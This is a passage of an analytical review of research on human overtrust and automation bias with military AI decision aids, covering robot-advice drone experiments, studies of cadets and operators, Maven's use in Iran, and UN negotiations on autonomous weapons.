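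The figures would be compatible if first answers had been correct more than 75% of the time when the robot was about to disagree, compared with 65% overall. That is unlikely, because the robot disagreed about 2,500 times, regardless of whether the first answer was correct. The article does not explain the discrepancy. Until someone checks the researchers' public data, it is safer to say that accuracy fell by up to about 20 points than to quote the reported fall of 23.7.

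### Looks, conversation and perceived intelligence

The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference to people's identifications, confidence or decisions about firing, although the researchers had expected it to make people defer more.

The second experiment varied how human the robot seemed. One version was the humanoid from the first experiment, with its gestures and facial expressions. Another was a camera-equipped machine that spoke the same lines in the same voice. The third looked like the second and gave the same spoken introduction, but then displayed its identifications only in a text box. Participants reversed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking machine and 65.1% with the text-only one.

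Holbrook and colleagues conclude that humanlike conversation modestly increases trust, whatever the robot looks like. Even that may be too strong, because each robot produced only about 850 disagreements, so gaps of three or four points could be due to chance. The effect they report as significant is a difference between robots in how much more often people reversed their decisions after the robot disagreed than after it agreed, so it also depends on the few reversals that followed agreement.

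The talking robots reacted to what participants did, for example by thanking them for changing their minds, which might have pressured people to give way. The text-only robot did not react at all, yet participants still reversed their decisions nearly two-thirds of the time, so social pressure explains little of the result.

Participants' opinions of the robot's abilities were more closely related to their behaviour. In both experiments, those who rated it as more intelligent reversed more of their identifications and more of their decisions about firing. In the second, participants also rated the robot's ability to do the task and their own, from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). On average they gave the robot 3.78 and themselves 2.85, and those who rated the robot further above themselves deferred to it more often.

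This suggests that people followed the robot because they thought it was competent. But they gave all these ratings after the last destination. Someone who had just reversed four of six answers may have rated the robot highly partly to make sense of those reversals.

### Was this overtrust?

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (2023), define overtrust as underestimating the harm that could come from following a robot's recommendation, the chance that the recommendation is wrong, or both. By that definition, the participants in the drone task overtrusted the robot, because they rated it as nearly "good" at a task at which it was no better than a coin toss. The definition does not address whether they were unreasonable to hold this mistaken belief.

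Suppose a participant is right 72% of the time and believes that the robot is right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and on these beliefs the chance that it is the robot is:

(0.80 × 0.28) / (0.80 × 0.28 + 0.20 × 0.72) ≈ 61%

The participant should therefore accept the robot's answer unless they remember the photograph particularly clearly. If they are 90% sure of their own answer, the robot's chance of being right falls to 31%, and they should keep their answer. Participants did roughly this, reversing when unsure and keeping their answers when confident. But they were wrong to believe the robot was competent, since it was right in only 28% of disagreements in the first experiment.

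They had some reason to believe this. The researchers introduced the robot as a partner that would give its own independent assessment, and the robot said it was programmed to process this kind of image. In the laboratory, it turned towards the photographs as if watching them. It also agreed with each participant's answer in the practice round.

Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants might have inferred that the robot was faulty, since it had said it was fallible and then disagreed with them half the time. But the disagreements were weak evidence of a fault. If a robot were right 80% of the time and a participant 72% of the time, they would disagree at 4.4 of the 12 destinations on average, and at six or more about a quarter of the time. Participants didn't learn any outcomes, so they could not have distinguished a random robot from a good one with much confidence.

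The warning that the robot was fallible counts more heavily against the participants, but it was vague. An adviser that is right 95% of the time is also fallible, and nothing in the warning suggested that this one was guessing. Every participant heard the warning, so the experiments cannot show whether it made anyone more cautious.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, report that a more specific warning can help somewhat. Their participants classified tissue samples in an imaginary medical task with a biased aid. Telling them the aid was wrong 20% of the time reduced their tendency to follow its errors more than telling them it was right 80% of the time. In another experiment, a general warning about errors and bias gave some protection, but participants with the aid still made more mistakes than people working alone. Those participants could also see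 the sample while they judged it. In the drone task, the marked photographs were no longer visible, so participants who took the warning seriously could check the advice only against their own memory.

Participants had no other evidence to check, so following the robot's errors was not automation bias. Most operators can replay a video or ask for a view from another sensor, and the experiments do not show how often people would defer to bad advice with those options.

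Participants also had to choose between enemy and civilian, and could not answer "I don't know". Offering that option might not help much. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which people answered hard questions about films and were free to decline. In one, participants without access to AI advice declined 36% of the time, and those who could ask for it were far less willing to decline.

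### Later evidence on deference

No direct replication of the drone experiments seems to have appeared by late 2026, but related studies help show which parts of the result are likely to hold elsewhere.

The drone experiments had no human adviser, so they cannot show whether people defer to AI more than to a human. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, made that comparison with 62 US military cadets, who had worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a hypothetical war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even though more soldiers would die, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again.

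The cadets therefore seem to have been about as open to a robot's advice as to a person's. But the dilemma had no correct answer, so the cadets who changed their minds were not making an error. The study also had no group that reconsidered without advice, and some cadets may have changed their answers simply because someone asked them again.

Evacuation studies make a stronger case that people overtrust robots, because participants can see the evidence against the robot, which participants in the drone task could not. Holbrook and colleagues describe earlier staged emergencies in which people followed a robot away from clearly marked exits, even after it had made obvious mistakes. Holbrook's team built a virtual-reality version in which a gunman attacks a university building. The robot gets lost twice, then tells participants to hide, and finally leads them towards the gunman while other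 people escape through nearby exits. UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of the laboratory, reports that more than half of participants in one of the laboratory's emergency simulations delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay.

To reduce deference, Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. Their results cast some doubt on the first idea, because participants chose an answer and rated their confidence in it before the robot gave its opinion, and they still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) proposes that the AI should estimate how much a person overtrusts it and respond accordingly. This would require an estimate of how reliable the AI's advice is, which is hard to establish when nobody learns the outcomes.

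Developers face this difficulty as well as operators. Holbrook and colleagues point out that comparing an aid's identifications with what really happened is of limited use if officials presume that the people killed in a strike were combatants unless proven otherwise. Officials would then record some of the aid's worst errors as successes, and an operator who asked how reliable the aid was would get a figure that was too high.

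## Whether military training and experience improve calibration

The people who deferred to a robot that gave random advice in the drone-strike experiments were students and members of the public. Official guidance on military AI relies on training to make real operators more careful, and training may do so. But soldiers, pilots and cadets also differ from students in age, motivation and skill at the task, and most studies of them cannot separate the effects of these differences from the effects of training.

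### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether knowing about AI changes how readily people follow its advice. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. They expected people with no knowledge of AI to distrust it, people with a little to overrate it, and people with a lot to fall somewhere in between. This pattern would be a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

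Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds, and some features were partly or completely hidden. In about nine rounds out of ten, a "team member" then gave an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or change it.

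The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was correct. The advice was therefore right only about half the time, even when the adviser was described as well tested, and participants did not know this.

Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. To see how this varied with knowledge of AI, Horowitz and Kahn combined scores for each person's familiarity with AI, factual knowledge of it and experience using it into an index of AI background. The table shows how often their statistical model predicts people would change an answer after advice from an AI.

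| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that beginners are slightly averse to AI, people with some background are the most prone to automation bias, and experts are better balanced. But the evidence about experts is limited. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both knowledge questions completely correctly. According to the model's published coefficients, the 16% in the last row is the prediction for someone with a perfect score of 1 on the index, but no participant scored above 0.86. At that score, the model predicts about 19%, hardly different from its prediction for a beginner.

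Half of the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. A separate analysis, more relevant to calibration, covers people who did badly in practice and counts only the times an algorithm's advice led them to correct a wrong answer or give up a right one. The share of these changes that were corrections rose from about 50% among people with the least AI background to nearly 70% among those with the most. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at deciding when to follow it, although this result too depends on the small number of people with the most AI background.

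Skill at the task also affected how people used advice. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time after receiving the AI's advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The best performers changed their answers more often when the AI was described as well tested (about 20% of the time) than when it was not (16%), while the worst performers responded much the same to both descriptions.

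### West Point cadets and young civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations and got a little course credit for completing the survey. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

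| | Young public (2022) | Cadets (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 52% | 77% |
| AI background index (0–1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Answers changed after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Correct AI advice "rejected", as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

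The paper also gives much lower switching rates, 0.116 for the public and 0.065 for the cadets. The two sets of figures are probably compatible. The public's rates for AI advice (0.121) and human advice (0.111) add up to 0.23, the overall rate in the table. This would happen if the researchers had divided the changes made after each kind of advice by the total number of rounds with advice of either kind. The true rates would then be about twice the smaller figures.

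This affects only the size of the most striking result about the cadets. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for well-tested advisers as for the others (0.085 against 0.046), which would correspond to about 17% and 9% of the advice they received. The young civilians made almost no distinction (0.117 against 0.114). Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' difference as a sign that they adjust their trust to evidence about a system. The cadets responded sensibly to what the researchers had told them, but this could not make them more accurate, because the well-tested advisers were no better than the others.

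The figures for wrong advice cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. In these rounds, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. The difference is statistically significant even though the cadets made this mistake only 20 times in total.

The true gap may be larger, because wrong advice can mislead only people whose first answer was right. If participants' first answers were as accurate as in practice, cadets abandoned about 11% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and civilians about 35%.

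The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues counted any failure to switch after correct advice as algorithm aversion, and seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. The 702 civilians had about 1,580 easier rounds with AI advice, and the analysis covers 1,592, so it can't have been limited to rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant. Since about half of the advice was correct, a rate of 45% would mean that people "rejected" roughly nine-tenths of all correct advice, but many of them had kept an answer that the AI confirmed.

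The paper therefore doesn't reliably show that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, or that cadets were as averse as civilians. Even when the AI did disagree, people may have kept their answer because they were confident in it rather than because they distrusted the AI, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

### Does training explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI make cadets better calibrated, but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all its cadets about working with AI, and made humans and machines on the battlefield its theme for the 2024–25 academic year. Defense One (2026) was less cautious, reporting that this and other efforts "seemed to work".

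A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. There were only two possible answers, so the civilians' 52% accuracy in practice was little better than guessing. Suppose a civilian who is right 52% of the time and a cadet who is right 77% of the time both believe that the adviser is right 80% of the time. When the adviser disagrees with them, the civilian should put the chance that the adviser is right at 79%, and the cadet should put it at 54%. The civilian has good reason to switch and the cadet has hardly any, even though they trust the adviser equally.

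The larger survey supports this explanation. Its best performers were ordinary members of the public, and they also switched less and paid more attention to how well tested the AI was.

After the researchers adjusted for practice scores, cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice. But five rounds are too few to measure a person's skill well. If everyone in the civilian group had been guessing, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 22 percentage points; it was actually 25. Most of the differences between civilians' scores may therefore have been due to luck, so adjusting for the scores would remove only part of the effect of skill.

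The cadets switched answers about as rarely for a human analyst (0.061) as for an AI (0.065). This suggests they were generally confident in their own answers, which also makes AI training a less likely cause. In the combined sample, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets' greater background in AI puts them further along the earlier survey's curve, towards good calibration. But the curve in that survey's model peaks at an index score of about 0.42, close to the cadets' average of 0.41, so under that model they should switch more than civilians. The comparison is rough because the two studies calculate the index differently and the earlier survey's raw averages peak at a lower score. Still, the curve does not clearly explain why the cadets switched less.

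The three-year gap between the surveys is another problem. ChatGPT and similar systems became widely available during that time, and the researchers accept that this accounts for some of the cadets' greater exposure to AI. They argue that the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. This is reasonable but incomplete, because civilians who had used a chatbot and seen it give false answers might also have become more careful by 2025.

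The groups differed in other ways too. West Point selects its students, nearly all of whom expect to become Army officers, so they may have taken a military identification task more seriously than people answering a general survey. The civilians came from nine countries, and the analysis did not adjust for nationality. A stronger test would give the task to cadets before and after a course on AI, or randomly assign some to take the course a term later.

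### Drone operators and pilots

Cadets have training but little experience. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested 22 qualified US Army drone operators who averaged about six years' experience. The operators used the Army's simulator for the Gray Eagle and Shadow drones.

During a 60-minute mission, operators searched a crowded civilian area for an important target. An aid also alerted them whenever it detected an enemy armoured vehicle, and each alert remained until the operator confirmed or denied that the vehicle was there. For 11 operators, 90% of the alerts were correct, and for the other 11, 70% were. The aid's errors were all false alarms.

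The researchers wanted the two aids to produce different levels of trust, for use in later studies. Trust scores did not differ on either of two standard questionnaires. On individual questions, operators with the better aid rated it as more consistent and said they were more inclined to believe it over themselves when unsure. But a few such differences could easily arise by chance when overall scores do not differ.

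With 11 people per group, the study was likely to detect only a very large difference, of about 1.2 standard deviations, so experienced operators may still notice an aid's reliability. The researchers had planned for 34 operators, but the pandemic restricted recruitment. They recorded how often operators clicked on the targets the aid suggested but reported only the trust ratings, so the study does not show whether operators with the poorer aid checked it more or accepted more of its errors.

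Trust seemed to depend more on the quality of the aid among operators who were more tired. All the operators took part in the evening, after a working day of more than 12 hours that had begun with physical training at about 5.30 a.m. Operators with the better aid trusted it more than the others trusted theirs, by 0.41 points among the least tired, 1.38 among the moderately tired and 5.02 among the most tired.

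Wilson and colleagues connect this with task-shedding, the most likely reason tired students relied less on their aid in the two-hour drone experiment. But the new evidence for task-shedding is weak. Dividing 22 people by aid and by three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average, so one or two unusual operators could have produced the largest difference. Trust ratings also don't show whether tired operators stopped using the aid.

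Trust depended much more clearly on accuracy in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), a study by the training company CAE. In it, 28 people flew an F-16 simulator while directing four uncrewed aircraft from a tablet in the cockpit. Half were pilots with a military background who averaged about 1,600 flight hours, and the rest had little or no flying experience.

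In each of four missions, participants had to destroy enemy air defences and ignore decoys. Software combined the sensor readings from the uncrewed aircraft into a score for each of five possible targets, and participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could check the scores against the readings from each aircraft. After each decision, they received a report on whether they had been right.

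On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated their trust at 3.82 on average in missions where most scores were accurate and 2.37 where most were misleading. They probably reacted more strongly than the Army's drone operators because the contrast between good and bad advice was much greater. Participants experienced both and learned the result each time, whereas each drone operator used only one aid, and even the poorer aid was right 70% of the time.

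Scielzo and Lin also report that early accuracy set the level of trust for the whole mission. Trust did not differ significantly between a mission with five good recommendations and one with three good recommendations followed by two bad ones. But most of the advice in the second mission was good, so its average trust might have been fairly high whatever the order. The order of errors also differs between the paper's text and its table of missions, though the trust ratings fit the text better.

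*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) offers better evidence that early experience with an aid affects how much people rely on it later. In a simulation, 28 participants used four or eight drones to find tornado survivors and deliver supplies. Software suggested routes, alternating between good and poor suggestions every three minutes. When a mission began with poor suggestions, participants later accepted fewer of the good ones.

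Eleven of these participants had served in the military, but only five had operated drones or their sensors. Those five did not find significantly more survivors or deliver significantly more supplies. With so few people, the comparison could have missed even a large benefit of experience.

### Soldiers with unfinished equipment

Soldiers in field exercises often have a more basic reason for distrust, which is that prototypes break down. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) followed 12 soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Eight operated or fired from armed robotic vehicles, and four worked in the crewed vehicles that controlled them. In live-fire tests, three of the four crews scored between 600 and 685 out of 700, while the least experienced crew scored 299.

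Despite substantial training, the soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the automated functions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the drivers of the robotic vehicles rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.57 on average, and the gunners rated it at 3.50. The soldiers had concerns about safety and reliability, some displays had technical faults, and the vehicles' speed was limited in autonomous mode.

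This could be disuse or good judgment. To tell which, the researchers would have needed to know how well the automated functions would have performed if the soldiers had used them. US Army drone operators provide a clearer example of disuse. According to Wilson and colleagues, operators of the Shadow drone sometimes reject its highly reliable automatic landing system and land manually, which involves a complex checklist and more risk of error.

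The gunners at Fort Carson also rated the vehicles' self-driving poorly, although they did not use it themselves. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have influenced them. In a crew, one person's bad experience with an aid could lower everyone's trust in it, or one person's enthusiasm could discourage others from checking it. Experiments in which students work alone cannot detect this kind of influence.

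A larger programme has so far produced methods more than results. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes data collected from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a tabletop war game to live fire with drones and an armed four-legged robot. The researchers used questionnaires, group discussions and recordings, some from cameras on soldiers' uniforms. At one event, they assigned 18 soldiers to drones with different levels of success. This could have shown whether trust follows performance, but the exercise ended when all three drones had broken.

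The researchers wrote their own trust questionnaire because existing ones came mainly from civilians. One question was whether soldiers would prefer an AI or a fellow soldier for tasks where a mistake could kill someone. In the answers, some positive questions about trust did not group with the others as expected, so the researchers concluded that the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly. They were still analysing the rest of the data when they published.

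### How the results compare with those from students

As in the studies of students, people in the simulator studies trusted an aid less when they saw it fail, and a bad start made them less willing to accept good advice later. The F-16 study also found misuse, with participants identifying far fewer targets correctly when the software's scores were misleading, even though they could have checked the readings behind them. But Scielzo and Lin do not report whether the pilots caught more of these errors than the novices did. They mainly compared the two groups' attitudes, and found that the pilots were more inclined to trust automation in general (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5). The pilots were also about 17 years older on average, so this difference may not come from flying experience.

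The strongest evidence against applying the student results to soldiers comes from *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*. The study tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close copy of a real targeting aid. Its two experiments found algorithm aversion instead of automation bias, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The sample is about nine times as large as the West Point one, and the task is closer to the decisions that worry critics of military AI.

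The result does not necessarily mean these soldiers oversee an aid well. Refusing a recommended strike because it might kill many civilians can be sound even if the aid has identified the target correctly. But soldiers who reject advice regardless of its quality are no better at telling good advice from bad than those who accept all of it. The result fits the reluctance to harm that Holbrook and colleagues saw in civilian participants.

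The Israeli researchers also found that explanations reduced the aversion. In the vehicle-selection experiments, explanations also made students accept more advice, but rarely helped them reject more of the wrong advice. If soldiers respond similarly, explanations could stop them from rejecting good advice too often, but leave them as likely as before, or more likely, to accept wrong advice.

Most of the other studies were too small to confirm or contradict the student experiments. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, a study needs about 64 people in each. The drone-operator study had 11 per group, the F-16 study had 14 pilots, and the Fort Carson study had 12 soldiers in total. The F-16 study compared the same pilots under different conditions, which makes it easier to detect smaller effects of an aid's accuracy but not differences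 between pilots and novices.

These studies of military personnel did not test several findings from studies of students. None compared an alarm prone to false alarms with one prone to misses, and none tracked operators' accuracy over a long, monotonous shift. The drone operators' mission lasted an hour, but the researchers measured trust only at the end.

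## What rules on military AI expect of the operator

Most of the soldiers in these studies worked with simulators, prototypes or survey pictures. But armed forces have already used decision aids in war, and governments have written documents on how people should oversee military AI. These documents assume that operators can learn a system's limits, understand its output, judge that output in time and stop the system if necessary.

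### Maven in the war against Iran

The Maven Smart System, which runs on software from the American company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. It uses computer vision and other machine learning to find possible targets and passes the information to commanders, who decide what to strike. Ukraine's Delta and Kropyva systems also combine battlefield sensor data and make recommendations, according to Kahn and colleagues.

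Before 2026, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the work of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Kahn and colleagues describe a hundredfold saving of time, but the number of staff also fell about a hundredfold, so the figure may refer to staff instead. If it does, far fewer people are now able to notice a mistake.

Most public information about Maven's use in Iran comes from the press, not official accounts. The Pentagon made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, a status meant to secure its funding. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, reports that the US carried out 13,500 strikes in Iran and that Maven supported almost all of them. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with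 Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them might be unable to keep up.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but people could have spent longer than that checking each target. Twenty reviewers working in parallel around the clock would have almost half an hour for each one, and planners may have checked many of the first day's targets weeks before the war. To judge how carefully people checked Maven's recommendations, outsiders would need to know how many reviewers there were, how long they took, what evidence they opened and how many recommendations they rejected. None of this appears to be public.

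The same gap makes it hard to interpret the American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, in which a UN mission reported 157 deaths. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not yet published its inquiry.

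Even if Petraeus is right, the strike involved automation bias only if reviewers had evidence that the building was a school and either did not look at that evidence or followed Maven despite it. If nothing available to them identified the school, even the most careful final review would not have prevented the strike.

### Which rules cover a decision aid

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, binds states whatever technology they use. Three newer texts deal specifically with AI or autonomy, but they differ in legal force and scope.

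| Text | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | Voluntary | Military AI in general, including decision aids |
| US Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023 version) | Binding within the US Defense Department | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Report of the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (September 2026) | Not binding | Weapons that can engage targets without an operator's intervention |

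The Political Declaration, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls on states to train people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand what it can and cannot do. This includes the commander who approves a target as well as the analyst at the screen. The training should enable them to make judgments suited to the situation and reduce the risk of automation bias.

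The US directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for training, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. It does not specify what level is appropriate or require a person to approve every target. The department must follow the directive but can rewrite it. In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues still cited the department's 2023 policy as the one that ensures human oversight.

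The directive covers some decision aids, because its semi-autonomous category includes weapons that point out possible targets and leave the selection to an operator. A separate planning platform such as Maven is harder to classify as a weapon. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), similarly treats software that draws an operator's attention to objects, but cannot respond to them itself, as assistance, not as an autonomous weapon. Of the three texts, only the voluntary one clearly covers a system like Maven.

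### What the UN expert group agreed

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a text. On 4 September 2026, after three years of talks, it adopted a report setting out elements of a possible future instrument.

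The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by its operator. An aid that leaves the attack to a person does not meet this definition when used alone. However, EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the wording is broad enough to include sensors and analysis software that only feed information to an autonomous weapon.

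The operator's approval may also affect whether a weapon meets the definition. The group's chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the personnel involved "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. A system that chooses targets within a broad category is still an autonomous weapon. The explanation implies that a weapon can fall outside the definition if people choose the specific group. It doesn't make clear whether people have "determined" a group that software proposed and they approved after a glance.

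The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was more detailed about the operator. Under this draft, states should train operators and their commanders, provide understandable interfaces, ensure weapons can be deactivated in time, reduce automation bias "as much as possible", and limit the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. Nearly all of this is advice about what states "should" do.

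The final text is weaker in several respects than a draft from June 2026. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean news magazine, compares the two. The group removed the requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain these weapons' behavior. It also dropped the limit on the number of attacks and the requirement for human approval of significant changes to a weapon's targets or mission.

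Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as "explainability" were unclear, and Türkiye argued that nobody can demand absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan replied that it wanted systems to be predictable, but not perfectly so. Italy argued that people need to understand how a system reaches its results to find its biases. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, the final report still requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

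Delegations also disagreed over whether to require "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". Pakistan had defined judgement as deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. Control is the power to act on those decisions, for example by stopping an attack or changing its target. Supporters of the first wording feared that the second would allow control without a human. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement from the final week, urged states to apply "human" to both words.

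The second wording prevailed. A United Nations transcript records Türkiye stating, before the report was adopted, that the report creates no new obligations and does not require constant direct human control.

The convention's members met in November and agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules, ABC News reports in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold, who campaigns for such rules, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol and that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate".

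### How to test whether a state has met its duties

A state can show that it ran a training course or installed a stop button more easily than it can show that these measures help an operator reject bad advice.

| Duty | What a tester would have to measure |
|---|---|
| Training | Correct and wrong advice accepted by trained operators, compared with similar operators still waiting for the course |
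| Understandable systems | Planted errors that operators find with the explanation and without it |
| Time to judge | Errors caught under different time limits, compared with the time operators get in service |
| Power to intervene | Time from the first sign of a fault until the attack stops, in unannounced tests |

Measuring the effect of training requires many cases in which the aid gives wrong advice. Suppose operators catch about 60% of an aid's errors, and the tester wants to estimate this rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. The tester needs about 92 decisions on wrong advice, even if the decisions are independent. An aid that is right 95% of the time has to make about 1,850 recommendations to produce that many errors. The tester can plant extra errors to save time, but operators may then check more carefully than they would in service.

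Asking operators what they think of a display is not enough to show that a system is understandable, since RoboLeader's users gave lower ratings to the display that helped them most. A tester should therefore plant the kinds of errors the aid makes, including omissions that no explanation would reveal.

Neither the Political Declaration nor the December 2025 draft sets a minimum time for a decision, though human judgement clearly takes time. One test would be to give operators progressively longer for each decision until they stop catching more errors. If they stop improving at two minutes but get only 20 seconds in service, they do not have enough time.

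A test of the power to intervene has to include the time the operator takes to notice the problem. In the Illinois drone simulation, busy pilots whose alert system was prone to false alarms took 16 seconds to look at their gauges after an alert. A stop button that works within a second is of little use to an operator that slow if the weapon strikes in ten seconds. For a decision aid, the equivalent power is the freedom to refuse a recommendation, so a tester would also need to find out whether commanders overrule or penalise people who refuse.

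Most of the experiments on wrong advice would test only part of Pakistan's definition of judgement, because they measure whether a person can tell that an identification or a route is wrong. An operator could identify every target correctly and still approve an attack that would kill too many civilians, so a test of the whole definition would also need cases in which the aid is right about the target but the strike is unlawful.

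### Does fast advice make approval a formality?

Several scholars whom Kahn and colleagues cite, including the lawyers Dorsey and Bo, warn that decision aids may turn operators from active decision-makers into passive recipients of the software's output. Others fear that this could undermine compliance with humanitarian law, which requires attackers to assess the target and the likely civilian harm. If the person approving a strike merely confirms the software's recommendation, perhaps nobody has made that assessment.

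Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that existing oversight satisfies the requirement for a human decision in name only. They blame incentives, political pressure and opaque systems as well as automation bias. If they are right, training operators will not be enough, because an operator who spots an error may still have good reasons to let it pass.

Kahn and colleagues reply that the failures critics blame on software are often human error, unless official procedures tell operators to follow the software uncritically. Their example is Lavender, which Israel has used in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants and recommend targets. Early reports that operators had only seconds to review its suggestions were probably wrong, they write, and its use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. This would shift responsibility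 from the operator to the commanders, but it would not show that the operator's approval was meaningful. If commanders accept too low a level of confidence, operators can follow the procedure perfectly and still approve many wrong targets.

Their case for training is weaker. They note that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies, and conclude that the bias is mainly a human factors and training problem. But if an aid's good record leads people to check it less, the problem comes partly from the aid's performance. Parasuraman and Manzey's review also found that training did not protect against the bias, and the West Point study could not show that training explained the cadets' results.

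Kahn and colleagues argue more convincingly that rejecting good advice can be as harmful as following bad advice. For example, if an aid correctly warns that a proposed target is a hospital, an operator who dismisses the warning as another false alarm may kill the patients. People tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action even when the results are the same, so a missed warning may attract less criticism than a mistaken strike.

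Suppose an aid recommends 1,000 targets and 900 are correct. Operators who approve every recommendation would authorise 100 wrong strikes. Operators who accept 90% of the correct recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones would authorise 40 wrong strikes and reject 90 valid targets. Their approval is clearly not a formality, but whether it saves lives overall depends on who would have died in the 60 wrong strikes they prevented and on what the 90 valid targets they rejected go on to do.

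Speed can also change the number of decisions. If an aid halves the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but lets a force carry out ten times as many strikes, the number of wrong strikes rises fivefold. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis of early American military AI in Somalia, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, and no evidence that AI had reduced it. The timing alone does not prove that AI caused the increase, but the finding shows why an operator's error rate is not enough to judge whether an aid protects civilians.
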